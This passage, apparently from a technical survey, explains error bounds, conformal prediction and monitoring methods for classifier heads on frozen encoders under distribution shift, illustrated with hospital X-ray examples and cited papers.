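The idea carries over to a linear head with two classes. Its prediction depends only on the embedding's position along the direction between the two weight vectors, so one can apply either bound to that single number and the label instead of the whole embedding. In the example with 4,096 features, if the head's weights are unrelated to the shift, this number typically moves by about a tenth of its standard deviation. The Hellinger distance falls from 0.997 to 0.035, and a system with 10% error gets an error bound of 13% instead of no guarantee. If the weights line up with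 the shift, the number moves by the full 6.4 standard deviations and there is again no guarantee.

Estimating the distance also becomes a one-dimensional problem, so a few hundred labelled samples per class give a reasonably good estimate. But the certificate now applies to only one head. A hospital with five heads needs five distances, and a shift that is harmless for one head can severely reduce the accuracy of another.

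## Using unlabelled data from the deployment site

A hospital can collect hundreds of images from a new scanner before any specialist labels them. These images show how the inputs have changed, but not which predictions are wrong. With one assumption about the missing labels, they are enough to bound a head's error at the new site. They can also help adjust conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible answers instead of one.

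### Bounding the error with a second head

In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) train a second head, the critic, to agree with the deployed head on images from the training distribution and disagree with it on unlabelled images from the deployment site. If the critic still can't disagree much on the deployment images, the deployed head probably works there too.

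Write D_old(h, g) for the share of old images on which two heads h and g give different answers, and D_new(h, g) for the share of new ones. The disagreement discrepancy is the gap between them:

Δ(h, g) = D_new(h, g) − D_old(h, g)

Let y* be the rule that gives every image its correct label. Disagreeing with y* means making an error, so

new error = old error + Δ(h, y*)

The hospital can't calculate Δ(h, y*) because it doesn't know the new labels. But it can calculate Δ(h, c) for a critic c, since comparing two heads' answers takes no labels. If the critic's gap is at least as large as the true one, then

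new error ≤ old error + Δ(h, c)

Suppose the head's error rate is 10% on old images, and the critic disagrees with the head on 3% of old images and 15% of new ones. Disagreement is 12 percentage points higher on the new images, so the head's error rate on them is at most 22%.

These shares come from samples, which must not include the images used to train the critic. With n_old labelled old images and n_new unlabelled new ones, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ after adding

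√( (4/n_old + 1/n_new) · ln(1/δ) / 2 )

With 1,000 images of each kind and 95% confidence, this term is 0.087, which raises the bound from 0.22 to 0.31. With 10,000 of each, the term is 0.027 and the bound is 0.25. Old images matter more because each one affects both the error estimate and the disagreement estimate. If the hospital had only 1,000 old images, the term would stay above 0.077 however many new images it collected.

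### Why the bound is only "almost" provable

The proof assumes that Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, c), which nobody can confirm without labels from the new site. The argument for this assumption is that the critic is trained to disagree with the head, whereas nobody chose the correct labels to make the head fail, so Δ(h, c) should usually be larger.

Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error. They defend the assumption as simple enough for people to judge when it might fail, and point out that no bound is possible without some assumption.

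The bound also assumes that one rule gives the correct labels at both sites. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) derives a more general version with an extra term λ, the smallest total error any single head could have across the two sites. If the images stay the same but doctors change the diagnosis for 8% of them, every head must be wrong about those images at one site or the other. Then λ is at least 0.08, and the bound rises from 0.22 to at least 0.30. Calculating λ requires labels from the new site.

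### How often the bound held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets, including satellite photographs and tissue from different hospitals. They compared it with four methods that estimate accuracy from the classifier's confidence. One of these is average thresholded confidence. If the classifier got 10% of the old images wrong, this method finds the confidence level that 10% of the old images fall below. It then estimates the error on the new images as the share of them that fall below the same level.

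The table covers networks that were not trained to make the two sites look alike. A prediction "held" if the true error was no higher than predicted.

| Method | Average distance from true error | Held | Average overestimate of accuracy when it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% | 11.8 points |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 points | 17% | 12.2 points |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30% | 8.4 points |
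| Confidence optimal transport | 6.9 points | 26% | 8.5 points |
| Critic using the full embedding | 28.1 points | 100% | – |
| Critic using the head's scores | 15.0 points | 98.9% | 0.1 points |
| The same, without the sampling term | 8.3 points | 76% | 7.2 points |

Even an unbiased estimate of the true error would be too low about half the time. These four were too low in 70% to 88% of cases, and they fell further below the true error when it was higher.

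A correction learned from the other datasets can make the estimates more cautious. With it, average thresholded confidence did not overestimate accuracy in 94.4% of cases, and its estimates were at least as close to the true accuracy as those from the critic using the head's scores. But when it did overestimate accuracy, it was still off by almost 9 points.

The assumption could also be checked against the benchmark labels. Among shifts with at least 500 test images, the data confirmed it almost beyond doubt in 56% for the full embedding and 26% for the head's scores. The rest were inconclusive. Most of these experiments trained the whole network on the old data, so they are only indirect evidence about frozen encoders.

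### How a richer embedding loosens the bound

The critic is a linear head, so the embedding's contents limit what it can do. Suppose one number in the embedding is 0 for every image from the old scanner and 1 for every image from the new one. A critic can copy the deployed head and add a large weight on that number in favour of "ill". Its output then matches the head's on every old image, but it labels every new patient ill. If the head labels 30% of new patients ill, the gap is 0.70 and the error bound is 0.80, even if the head gives that number no weight and works well.

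Embeddings often contain traces of the scanner or hospital, so this problem is realistic for frozen encoders. Giving the critic only the head's scores removes many of these traces, which is why the bound in the table was tighter. Keeping only the directions in which the embedding varies most also tightens the bound, but if too few remain, the critic can no longer produce a large enough gap and the bound starts to fail. Rosenfeld and Garg found that the critic then takes longer to train to match the head's predictions on old images, which is a rough warning sign.

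Training an encoder to make the sites indistinguishable causes a similar failure. If a critic has a gap of 0.12, checking whether the critic disagrees with the head is enough to identify an image's site with 56% accuracy, given equal numbers of images from each site. This training therefore hides the gap too, whether or not the head still works. For networks trained this way, the bound based on the head's scores held only 75% of the time.

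Finding the best critic is also difficult. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the usual training losses can miss the largest gap even with unlimited data. Their replacement loss found a larger gap in almost 80% of tests, so some earlier bounds were probably too low. Mishra and Liu instead tighten the bound by no longer rewarding the critic for disagreeing with the head on new images that resemble old ones. This is safe only if the head makes no more errors on those images at the new site than at the old one.

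### Estimating accuracy without a bound

More recent methods add other sources of information. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) checks a classifier against a large pre-trained model, because under shift a classifier's confidence can stop tracking its accuracy, and similar models can make the same mistakes. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses provisional labels to rank frozen chest X-ray encoders for a new hospital. The ranking can help the hospital choose an encoder, but even the top-ranked encoder may not perform well enough to use.

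A head's error rate can be very high when its decision threshold no longer suits the data. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) trained a probe on a frozen video-language model to predict whether the model had seen enough of a video to answer a question. On an outside benchmark, the probe was 13.8% accurate with its original threshold and 86.8% accurate with one chosen using the new data. Estimating the new share of positive cases from the probe's own predictions could not correct the threshold, because those predictions depended on it.

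### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction starts from a classifier and a set of labelled calibration examples. A score s(x, y) measures how poorly the label y fits the input x. One common choice is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to y. The procedure is:

1. Calculate the score of the correct label for each of n calibration examples.
2. Choose a target, such as 90%, and write it as 1 − α.
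3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take number ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ as the threshold q, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. For a new input, output every label with a score of at most q.

With 99 calibration X-rays and a 90% target, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.8, the answer set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.2. A patient with probabilities of 0.55 for pneumonia, 0.30 for heart failure and 0.15 for healthy gets the set {pneumonia, heart failure}.

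The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new one is equally likely. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. Under exchangeability, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. The set leaves out the correct diagnosis only if that rank is above 90, which happens with probability at most 10%.

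This argument holds even if the classifier and the encoder are inaccurate. A poor classifier gives low probabilities to correct labels, which raises q and makes the sets larger. In the extreme case, a set contains every diagnosis, so it always includes the correct one but doesn't help the doctor rule any out.

The 90% coverage guarantee is also an average over patients. If 10% of patients have pneumonia and the rest are healthy, prediction sets that always include "healthy" and never include "pneumonia" reach 90% coverage. Calibrating each class separately prevents this. The guarantee for each class still holds under pure label shift, because patients with the same diagnosis remain exchangeable.

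Images from a new scanner are not exchangeable with the calibration images, so the standard coverage guarantee of conformal prediction no longer applies. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, calibrated a classifier's prediction sets for 90% coverage on clean ImageNet photographs. On the most severe corruptions in ImageNet-C, the sets contained the correct label only 30% of the time.

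### Changing the calibration level

If the total variation distance between the old and new populations is 0.05, the probability of any event differs between them by at most 5 percentage points. This includes the event that the answer set contains the correct label, so sets with 90% coverage on old data have at least 85% coverage on new data. To guarantee 90% coverage on new data, the hospital has to calibrate for 95% on old data.

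For finite samples, Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, give the calibration level for a total variation of ρ as

1 − ((α − ρ)(n + 1) − 2) / n

With n = 1,000, α = 0.10 and ρ = 0.05, this is 95.2%. The threshold moves from the 901st smallest score to the 952nd. At ρ = 0.10, the only safe choice is to include every label.

That limit is a serious problem for embeddings that reveal which hospital the data came from. In the tests by Grisi and colleagues, the probe on Virchow2's embeddings implied a total variation of at least 0.91 between two hospitals. Coverage depends only on the scores of the correct labels, which may have shifted much less, but measuring that shift requires labels.

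### Lévy-Prokhorov sets

Aolaritei and colleagues allow two kinds of change at once. Every score can move by up to ε, and a share ρ of the scores can move anywhere. Apart from a small correction for sample size, the worst-case threshold is

q = (the 1 − α + ρ quantile of the old scores) + ε

For example, suppose the score is the negative logarithm of a label's probability, with a 90% quantile of 1.6 and a 95% quantile of 2.3. Ordinary calibration includes labels with a probability of at least 0.20. With ρ = 0.05 and ε = 0.5, the threshold rises to 2.8 and the probability cut-off falls to 0.06.

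Together, ε and ρ cover the two cases in the previous section that one distance or the other could not handle. A faulty pixel moves every score slightly, which ε allows for, and an outbreak changes the mix of patients, which ρ allows for. But an outbreak that raises pneumonia from 10% to 30% of patients shifts the distribution by 0.2 in total variation, which is too large for a useful 90% guarantee.

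The guarantee holds for every population within the chosen limits, so the difficulty is choosing them. Converting a limit on changes to the image into a limit on changes to the score requires a Lipschitz constant. Aolaritei and colleagues found that estimates of this constant made the prediction sets too large, so they used a smaller value that worked in their tests, which weakens the guarantee. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs with 182 classes, well-chosen limits gave 90% coverage with about 7 classes per set. They needed labelled test photographs to find those limits, and they leave automatic estimation to future work.

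### Wasserstein-regularized prediction

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, predict numbers, such as traffic speeds, so their answer sets are ranges of values. They assume that the new data are an unknown mixture of several training sources. If W is the Wasserstein distance between the old and new scores, and L is the greatest height of the old scores' density curve, then

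difference in coverage ≤ √(2 · L · W)

This bound is loose for small shifts. With L = 1 and W = 0.01, it allows coverage to change by 14 points.

To reduce W, the method first uses unlabelled inputs from the new site to weight the calibration data so that it resembles the new data, which addresses covariate shift. It then adds a training penalty to reduce the differences between sources that remain after weighting, which addresses concept shift. A hospital with a frozen encoder could apply this to a head on top of it, but the weights are difficult to estimate for embeddings with thousands of dimensions. Even on the smaller problems tested, weighting made coverage worse on one traffic dataset.

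Across six datasets, the method reduced the average difference from the target coverage to 3.2%. Its ranges were 37% narrower than those from a worst-case method, but wider than those from ordinary conformal prediction. The narrower ranges come without the worst-case method's guarantee of meeting the target coverage for any mixture of the sources.

### Optimal transport with unlabelled data

Correia and Louizos make no assumption about the type of shift. For each unlabelled image, they calculate the score of every possible label. The correct label's score must lie between the lowest and the highest, so the unknown distribution of correct scores lies between two known ones. This gives an upper bound on the coverage gap averaged over all coverage targets from 0% to 100%. They then reweight the old calibration examples to minimize that bound.

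A small average gap doesn't guarantee a small gap at 90%, so the adjusted sets have no 90% guarantee. The lowest and highest scores are also far apart. A second version uses narrower limits, based on labels drawn at random and labels drawn from the classifier's own probabilities. These limits usually contain the true distribution, but not always.

The table gives coverage for a 90% target, with the average number of classes per set in brackets. ImageNet-C has 1,000 classes.

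| Calibration | iWildCam | ImageNet-C, mildest | ImageNet-C, most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.6% (24) | 78.7% (3) | 29.8% (3) |
| Estimated covariate-shift weights | 80.3% (26) | 84.0% (5) | 48.2% (29) |
| Optimal transport, guaranteed limits | 85.2% (38) | 92.7% (18) | 74.7% (151) |
| Optimal transport, narrower limits | 88.2% (46) | 94.8% (29) | 84.0% (266) |
| Best possible | 90.0% (52) | 89.8% (11) | 89.7% (339) |

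The second row uses importance weighting, which counts an old example more heavily if similar inputs are more common at the new site. This restores the guarantee under covariate shift if the weights are exactly right. Here the weights had to be estimated, and the method helped much less than optimal transport.

On the mildest corruptions, the narrower limits led to sets nearly three times as large as necessary. On the most severe, even the best possible calibration needed 339 classes per set, because the classifier could no longer tell the classes apart. The iWildCam sets contain many more classes than the 7 that Aolaritei and colleagues report, probably because the classifiers differ.

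Reweighting can make coverage worse when there is little or no shift, so Correia and Louizos recommend checking for shift first. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, instead calibrate on new images with provisional labels from the classifier. They prove a lower limit on coverage that holds if the shift in each class's images is bounded, but the prediction sets are again larger.

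### A stability guarantee that needs no labels

Unlabelled data are enough for a full conformal guarantee if the guarantee is about stability. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) apply six mild changes to each calibration image, such as a small rotation or JPEG compression. For each image, they record √2 times the largest distance that any of the changes moves the classifier's scores. One of these changes can alter the prediction only if the gap between the top two scores is no larger than this number.

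With 999 unlabelled images from the new scanner and an allowed risk of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest of these numbers. If the threshold is 1.8, the system certifies any new image whose top score exceeds the next highest by more than 1.8. The chance that a new image is certified and one of the six changes alters its prediction is at most 5%. The guarantee held in all 84 experimental runs.

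The 5% is a share of all images, so if the system certifies only 10% of images, up to half of the certified ones could still be unstable. A stable prediction can also be wrong, as with the earlier pixel certificates.

### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Concept shift can be impossible to detect from unlabelled data. If two hospitals have identical collections of X-rays but label them differently, any method that uses only the images must give both the same error bound, even if the head is right at one and wrong at the other.

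Unlabelled data can also reveal a change without revealing its cause. If more X-rays look hazy, there may be an outbreak of pneumonia, or the new scanner may be adding haze to images of healthy lungs. A method that assumes label shift would report an outbreak in both cases. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), most work on estimating performance without labels makes strong assumptions about the cause of a change, but in practice the population and the quality of the data can change together.

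Comparing only embeddings can miss even more. For example, the encoder described earlier gave the same embedding to two types of X-ray, one always from ill patients and the other always from healthy patients. Comparing the original images as well would detect a change in the mix of the two types, but measuring its effect on accuracy would require labels.

A small labelled sample avoids these problems. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) uses recent labelled examples from the new site to learn where an existing classifier is likely to fail, without access to its original training data. A simple accuracy check on the 200 labelled images in the earlier scanner example gave a sampling error of 8.7 points. The critic's bound needs 1,000 labelled old images and 1,000 unlabelled new ones for the same sampling error, and it still depends on the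 critic's gap and an assumption that nobody can check without labels.

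## What cannot be guaranteed when the future is unrestricted

No method can certify accuracy on arbitrary future data, because two possible futures can provide exactly the same evidence and have opposite correct answers. Every guarantee so far has restricted the future in some way, such as by bounding the size of the shift, specifying the type of change or making an assumption about the missing labels.

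### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a hospital has labelled X-rays from its old scanner and ten unlabelled ones from a new scanner. None of the new images is identical to an old one. The table describes two worlds that differ only in which of the new patients are ill.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled old X-rays | the same | the same |
| Unlabelled new X-rays | the same | the same |
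| New patients who are ill | 1 to 5 | 6 to 10 |
| New patients the head calls ill | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| Accuracy on new X-rays | 80% | 20% |

The head gives the same answers in both worlds because the hospital built it from the same data. Each answer that is right in world A is wrong in world B, so for any head

accuracy in A + accuracy in B = 1

A certificate is also calculated from the data, so it is the same in both worlds. If it guarantees more than 50% accuracy, it is false in at least one of them. A method whose certificates are false at most 5% of the time in each world can therefore produce such a certificate at most 10% of the time. If the head is already fixed, every new label could be the opposite of its prediction, so the only accuracy that can be guaranteed in every world is zero.

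Neither more unlabelled images nor a better encoder would help, because the new images have the same embeddings in both worlds. Covariate shift also holds in both worlds because no image occurs at both sites, so a single labelling rule can fit all the old and new labels in each world.

A radiologist may well be right to reject world B because patients 1 to 5 have obvious pneumonia, but that judgment relies on knowledge of how new images relate to old ones. A certificate that relies on this knowledge has to state it as an assumption. The earlier guarantees work by excluding one of the worlds. For example, the Wasserstein bound covers only worlds in which the new images are close, on average, to old images with the same label.

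### Assumptions that seem sufficient

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, used the two-worlds argument to test three common assumptions about an old site and a new one:

- **Covariate shift.** An image has the same probability of each label at both sites.
- **A small gap between the images.** Any two heads of the chosen type disagree about equally often at both sites.
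- **A small joint error.** Some single head of that type has a low error rate at both sites.

The gap is the largest difference in disagreement that any pair of heads can produce. With D_old and D_new again standing for the shares of old and new images on which two heads disagree,

gap = max over h, g of |D_new(h, g) − D_old(h, g)|

The joint error is the quantity λ from the previous section, the smallest total error of any single head across the two sites. A small gap and a small λ together are sufficient, because every head of the chosen type satisfies

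new error ≤ old error + gap + λ

The impossibility theorems show that covariate shift is not enough when combined with only a small λ or only a small gap. In either case, for any learning method and any number of labelled old images and unlabelled new ones, some labelling satisfies the assumptions but gives the method at least a 50% chance of an error rate of 50% or more. The theorems cover simple cut-off rules and linear heads.

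A version of one of their examples shows how a small gap can mislead. Suppose each X-ray has a whole-number score from 1 to 2,000, and a head classifies a patient as ill if the score is above some cut-off. The 1,000 old images have the odd scores and are all healthy, while the 1,000 new ones have the even scores and are all ill. Two cut-offs disagree only on the scores between them, where the numbers of odd and even scores differ by at most one, so the gap is only 0.001. But a head that is perfect on the old images classifies at least 999 of the 1,000 new patients as healthy. The joint error λ is 0.999, and nobody can discover this without labels for the new images, because the hospital would have the same data if all the new patients were healthy and λ were zero.

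Another pair of examples concerns importance weighting. Suppose scores now run from 0 to 1, and a head calls a patient ill if the score is *below* a cut-off. Old scores are spread evenly. Patients who score between 0.85 and 0.95 are healthy, and all others are ill. The best cut-off is 0.85, which gives a 5% error rate.

All the new images score above 0.95. The earlier patients in that range are ill, so giving them more weight moves the cut-off up to 1.

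| New patients | Error without weighting | Error with weighting |
|---|---|---|
| All ill | 100% | 0% |
| All healthy | 0% | 100% |

In both cases λ is at most 0.10. The second row violates covariate shift, but the proof restores it by interleaving the old and new scores above 0.95, as in the odd and even example, so that no score occurs at both sites.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a small gap and a small λ as both necessary. This means that when either is large, no method is guaranteed to succeed without further assumptions. A head can still succeed, as in the table, where the gap is 0.95 in both rows and each row has a method that makes no errors.

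Requiring the old data to cover the new data rules out these examples, but the amount of data needed can still be enormous. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* proves that it can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Ben-David's *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (2012) considers a case where every possible image is at least half as common at the old site as at the new one, and the learner knows a very simple class of rules that includes a perfect one for the new site. In the worst case, the learner still needs, in total, roughly the square root of the number of possible images. For grey images of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 levels, that is about 10^60,000.

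The rules in that proof can assign almost arbitrary labels to similar images, but real diagnoses are not that arbitrary. If nearby images usually have the same label, copying the label of the nearest old image works, although the data required still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### Perfectly aligned embeddings, maximal error

An encoder can make the two hospitals look identical and still lead to an error rate of 100%. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example with two features, which we can take to be the exposure of an X-ray and the haziness of the lungs. Haze means illness at both hospitals, and each row below makes up half of its hospital's images.

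| Hospital | Lungs | Exposure | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | hazy | dark | ill |
| Old | clear | bright | healthy |
| New | hazy | bright | ill |
| New | clear | dark | healthy |

Suppose an encoder keeps only the exposure. Half of the embeddings are "dark" and half are "bright" at each hospital, so the two sets match perfectly. A head that calls dark images ill makes no errors at the old hospital and gets every patient wrong at the new one. (One formula in the paper names the wrong feature, but the argument is unaffected.)

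An encoder that keeps only the haze also matches the two hospitals perfectly, and it allows perfect diagnosis at both. But the old labels and the new images provide no basis for preferring it, so no method can be sure of choosing it. This problem is separate from the accuracy lost by aligning sites whose disease rates differ.

Johansson and colleagues also proved that, once the type of head is fixed, passing images through an encoder cannot widen the gap or lower λ. In this example, keeping only the exposure reduces the gap to zero but raises λ from 0 to 1. Training that rewards alignment reduces the gap, which a developer can measure, but may also increase λ, which the developer can't measure.

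### How many training sites are enough

Data from several hospitals can rule out misleading clues such as exposure. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) calculated how many hospitals this takes. They assumed that the training hospitals and future ones are independent random draws from the same pool, and that some head of the chosen type has a reasonably low error rate at every hospital in the pool.

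The method picks the head with the lowest worst-case error across the training hospitals. Ordinary training on the pooled data can make a worse choice. Suppose one head has a 30% error rate at every hospital, and another has 0% at half of them and 50% at the rest. Pooled training chooses the second because its average error is lower, at 25%, even though it is useless at half of the hospitals.

The number of hospitals needed depends on how freely a head's performance can vary from one hospital to another. A head is good at a hospital if its error rate there is below 20%, and bad if it is above 30%. Heads "shatter" a group of hospitals if, for every subset of the group, some head is good at every hospital in the subset and bad at all the rest. Shattering three hospitals takes eight heads, one for each subset. The domain shattering dimension, d, is the size of the largest group that the heads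 can shatter. If d is high, good results at the training hospitals are weak evidence of good results at the others.

With n training hospitals, the share of hospitals in the pool where the chosen head is bad is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

constant × (d · log² n + log(1/δ)) / n

This requires the best head's worst error to be slightly below the "good" limit, to allow for measurement error at each hospital. The theorem doesn't specify the constant. If it were 1, the bound would be 24% for 100 hospitals and 5% for 1,000, even with d = 1 and 95% confidence. A nearly matching lower bound shows that the formula can't be improved much in general.

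A developer also needs a value for d. Dwork and colleagues proved that d is 1 if all the hospitals are similar enough, and never more than about V · log(1/α). The margin between good and bad is α, which is 0.10 in this example. V is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the heads can label in every possible combination. For linear heads on DINOv3-7B's 4,096 numbers, V is 4,097, so a developer relying on this limit alone could need many thousands of hospitals.

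Checking a finished head is much easier than choosing one. If a head is good at 59 hospitals drawn at random after its training, we can say with 95% confidence that it is good at more than 95% of the pool. A head that failed at 5% or more of hospitals would pass all 59 tests less than 5% of the time. This calculation doesn't involve d, but it still relies on random sampling, and most developers test at whichever hospitals agree to take part.

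### Sites chosen by an adversary

In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) drop the assumption that future sites come from the same pool as the training sites. Their example is a diagnostic tool developed with data from large hospitals and then used in rural clinics. If the hospitals are all alike and a clinic is very different, no amount of hospital data can guarantee a low error rate at that clinic. They therefore prove a relative guarantee, for a task they call adversarial domain generalization.

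Each training hospital eliminates the heads whose error rate there is above a limit β. The remaining heads fit all the evidence equally well. The guarantee is that the chosen head will do no worse at any new site than the worst remaining head, apart from a small allowance ε:

new error ≤ (largest new error of any remaining head) + ε

In the example with exposure and haze, data from the old hospital rule out neither the head that uses exposure nor the one that uses haze. The worst remaining head is wrong about every patient at the new hospital, so the guarantee is vacuous. Adding a training hospital where exposure is unrelated to illness would rule out the exposure head, because it would get half of that hospital's patients wrong. If these were the only two candidates, the guarantee would then be an error rate of at most ε at the new hospital. Adding a hospital with the same pattern as the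 first would not improve the guarantee, however many patients it had.

A hospital usually can't state this guarantee as a number, because the remaining heads' error rates at the new site are unknown. Unlabelled images partly solve this. If at least one remaining head is accurate there, each of the others can be wrong only about as often as it disagrees with that head. The existence of an accurate head is an assumption about the new site, much like the one behind the critic in the previous section.

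#### How much data this takes

The number of labelled images needed from k training hospitals is roughly

β / (β − α)² × k × (V + log(1/δ))

Here α is an error rate that some head achieves at every training hospital. With α = 0.05, β = 0.10, 100 hospitals and a linear head on 4,096 numbers, this is about 16 million images, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The factor k arises because a head might fail at only one hospital in 100, so the developer has to check every hospital thoroughly. Dwork and colleagues also consider a relaxed version, which keeps heads that fail at up to a share γ of the hospitals. A head now has to fail at many hospitals to be eliminated, so the developer can check a random selection of hospitals, and 1/γ replaces k in the formula. With γ = 0.1, the requirement falls to about 1.6 million images. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the worst remaining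 head may be one that the strict version would have eliminated.

#### Why a few labels from the new site may not help

It would be natural to expect a few labelled images from the new site to reduce the amount of data needed from the old ones. In the worst case they don't, until their number reaches roughly

(V + log(1/δ)) / ε²

The threshold is about the number of labelled images needed to train a head on the new site's data alone. The proof uses a large set of candidate heads whose error rates at the new site differ only slightly. When labels are noisy, distinguishing error rates that differ by ε takes around 1/ε² examples, so a small sample cannot rule out enough of the candidates. For a head that uses ten embedding values, the VC dimension V is 11, so with ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence the threshold is around 5,600 images.

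This result applies only to choosing a head in the worst case. The argument for checking a finished head on a small labelled sample still holds, because the sampling error of that check doesn't depend on V.

### Does broad pre-training make the future familiar?

One reply to all this is that modern encoders have trained on so many images that little in the future will be new to them. For this to give a guarantee, someone would have to show that the tested data covers the future data. Ben-David measures coverage by comparing how common each possible input is in the two. If C is the smallest ratio of its old frequency to its new one, and the labelling rule stays the same, then

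new error ≤ old error / C

If every kind of image is at least half as common in the old data as in the new, C is 0.5, and an error rate of 2% can rise to at most 4%. But if one scanner supplied 0.1% of the old images and supplies all of the new ones, C is at most 0.001 and the bound exceeds 100%. If the new data contains any kind of image that is missing from the old data, C is zero and there is no bound.

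The old error in this formula is estimated from labelled data for the task. The two-worlds argument still applies if the head's labelled data includes no images from the new scanner, even if the encoder saw a million unlabelled ones during pre-training. Familiar embeddings do not guarantee a low error either. In the exposure and haze example, the old hospital's embeddings cover the new hospital's perfectly (C = 1), but the error rises from 0 to 100% because the same embedding has a different diagnosis at each hospital.

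Broader coverage does lower the risk. If a share u of future images falls outside the tested data, and C now applies only to the rest, then

new error ≤ old error / C + u

With an old error of 2%, C = 0.5 and u = 5%, the bound is 9%. If collecting labelled data reduces u to 1%, the bound falls to 5%. Broad pre-training may also help without changing this bound. For example, adding drawings to CLIP's training data more than doubled its accuracy on renditions. But u depends on where people use the system, and if the future is unrestricted, u can be 100%.

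### Stating the permitted operating conditions

The practical solution is to specify in writing which future conditions are covered. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2024) is taking this approach in its guidance for machine-learning applications. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, a central part of the agency's approach is defining an operational design domain, the conditions in which the machine-learning part of a system will operate. The researchers add that developers get no further guidance on how to define this domain, and they propose their own method.

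EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act, but they are not final. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that public comments had closed in March and that the agency had not yet responded to them. EASA plans a second proposal that will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

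A hospital could write a similar statement for its X-ray system:

> This certificate applies to frontal chest X-rays of adults, taken on scanner models A and B with the listed software versions and image preparation. The labelled test data includes both fixed and portable X-rays from each model. Between 5% and 30% of patients have pneumonia, under the diagnostic definition in use at the time of testing. The certificate does not cover children, other scanners or other software versions.

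A computer can check the scanner and software version of each image, but checking the share of patients with pneumonia requires diagnoses. A change in the definition of pneumonia would be concept shift.

Limiting the inputs is not enough, because worlds A and B both satisfy a condition such as "images from scanner B". Each permitted condition, and each combination of conditions, also needs labelled test data or a stated assumption that connects it to conditions with labels. In the example from Johansson and colleagues, the old hospital had both dark and bright images, and both hazy and clear lungs. Every X-ray at the new hospital would therefore have passed a check of each feature separately, even though the head was wrong on all of them.

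## Monitoring a certified system and withdrawing its certificate

A written list of permitted conditions lets a hospital reject images from an unlisted scanner. But a listed scanner's detector can wear out, and the mix of patients can change. Any guarantee about a population, such as a minimum accuracy, therefore needs checking for as long as the system is in use. After release, the hospital should:

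1. Choose a number to watch for each guarantee, such as the error rate, the head's confidence, or the distance from a new embedding to the nearest calibration embeddings.
2. Set an alarm rule with a known limit on false alarms.
3. Have specialists label a random sample of new images, including ones that look ordinary.
4. After an alarm, have the system abstain on the affected images and send them to a specialist.
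5. Use new labels to recalibrate, or withdraw the guarantee if the labels can't support it.

### Betting that something has changed

Ordinary statistical tests suit a single check. If a hospital runs an independent test every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Betting-based tests limit the total chance of a false alarm over any length of time.

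Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, apply such a test to a model's errors. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each patient that the error rate exceeds a permitted limit ε:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ · (z − ε))

Here z is 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right, and λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing z. With ε = 0.10 and λ = 1, an error multiplies the wealth by 1.9 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.9. If the true error rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 1, so the gambler can't expect to make money.

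Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 100. The average final wealth can't exceed 1, so the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1 in 100. An alarm at 100 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 1%, however long or often the hospital checks. An alarm at 20 would limit it to 5%.

Now suppose a change raises the error rate to about 21%. The logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

0.21 × ln 1.9 + 0.79 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.05

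per patient, or 5% in log terms. Growing from 1 to 100 takes ln 100 / 0.05 = 4.6 / 0.05, or about 92 labelled patients.

The delay is longer if the gambler has already lost money. At the permitted error rate of 10%, this bet typically lowers the log of the gambler's wealth by about 0.03 per patient. After 100 patients at that rate, the wealth has fallen to about 0.05, and the alarm then takes about 153 patients instead of 92.

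A hospital that uses five heads could test each one separately, but the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 5%. Raising the alarm only when the average of the five wealths reaches 100 limits that chance to 1%. One head can still trigger this alarm alone if its wealth reaches 500, which takes about 124 patients at 5% growth.

### Detecting changes without labels

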